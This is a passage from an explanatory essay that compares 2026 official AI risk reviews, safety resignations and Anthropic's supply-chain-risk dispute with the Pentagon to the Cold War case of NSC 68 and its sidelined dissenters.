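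Skeptics answer that such an estimate is not a measurement. Engineers can calculate the chance of a reactor accident from how often each part fails, but no one has comparable data on human extinction. Khlaaf and West consider these risks speculative and want reviewers to judge a system by how it performs in a specified use. Skeptics can also point out that two of the most frightening stories of 2026, about the classified systems and the November outages, proved less alarming once people looked into them. And a model's ability to find flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. Mozilla, for example, fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

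Khlaaf and West think that foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as Claude, are too unreliable and insecure for many military uses, and that deploying them could get soldiers and civilians killed. They worry less about extinction than the official reviewers do, but more than the Pentagon does about systems it already wants to use. Bohlen's views were similarly hard to classify, since he supported rearmament but rejected NSC 68's account of Soviet aims.

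Who counts as a dissenter therefore depends on the document. The Gladstone report warned of extinction, so its missing dissenters were mostly skeptics. For Hegseth's strategy, they would be people who think moving too fast is the greater risk. The worried experts are mainly arguing about what is at stake and the skeptics about what anyone can know, so neither side's best argument refutes the other's. The same difference existed in 1950 between the damage two hundred bombs could do and the unknown chance that Moscow would use them.

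### The price of dissent

The Soviet specialists suffered little for disagreeing with NSC 68. Kennan had lost his influence before the drafting began, and Bohlen came back from Paris to a senior post where he could reopen the argument. People who disagree about AI have sometimes faced worse consequences, though usually from a company or over a different question.

By September 2026 several AI researchers had resigned over safety, PBS News reported in *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026). Jacob Coxon left Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and did slow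 down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

Robinson's departure is more relevant to official reviews, because government testers depend partly on what companies tell them about their models. It doesn't show that OpenAI changed a safety report. Giving up a well-paid job is good evidence that someone's objection is sincere, but weak evidence that it is correct. People who leave can speak more freely, but they no longer see unreleased models, so their knowledge goes out of date. Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading developers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026). If many do, the next edition of the report he chairs will have fewer sympathetic readers inside those companies.

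Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was about how the military could use AI, not how dangerous AI was. The company had won a $200 million contract in July 2025 and was the first to put a frontier model on classified networks. It refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, talks broke down, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. According to The Cipher Brief, the government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries. Sen. Mark Warner had accused the Defense Department of trying to "bully a leading U.S. company" (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner Raises Alarm Over Defense Dept Pressure on Anthropic*, 2026).

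The designation is itself an official finding of danger, and judges have disagreed about whether it was honest. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one, accepting the argument that the company's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both rulings in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

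The California ruling comes closer than anything else in 2026 to establishing that the government issued a judgment of risk to punish disagreement. But it concerned a company, and no court has found that the government punished an expert for an assessment of a model. The nearest case is Burns, who, according to the Post, lost the directorship of a testing center because of where he had worked. Even without being threatened, researchers who have worked at Anthropic could conclude that their employment history might count against them too, and they are some of the people a government would most want to consult.

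### What can one Cold War case prove?

Someone might object that NSC 68 is a single paper from 1950 about a foreign dictatorship, and that anyone looking for a precedent could have picked another. The appeasement of Hitler suggests that governments underestimate threats, while the panic over a missile gap suggests that they overestimate them. People also remember the cases that ended badly or caused a scandal, and historians seldom study assessments that left out dissenters and turned out to be right.

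The objection holds against any prediction based on NSC 68, because one case can't show how often governments ignore their experts or whether they usually err toward alarm. Adding the estimates on Cuba and Iraq doesn't help, since people remember those for their mistakes too. To measure these tendencies, researchers would need a large sample of assessments chosen without regard to how they turned out, along with the drafts and rejected comments, and no such sample exists for most secret papers.

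A single well-documented case can still show that something is possible and how it happens. The memoranda of 1950 show that the drafters consulted at least one expert whom the president did not hear, and that some officials signed NSC 68 although their support depended on its cost. This gives investigators specific things to look for in an AI review, such as an objection that never reached the decision-maker.

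Evidence about AI therefore has to come from AI cases. The conclusions that the Commerce Department's testers stopped publishing and that Warner's sentence lost its qualifications would be just as strong without NSC 68. The precedent can even mislead people. A journalist who expected every official review to hide its skeptics might have looked for a dissenter like Kennan in November 2026 and missed that the testing center had stopped publishing.
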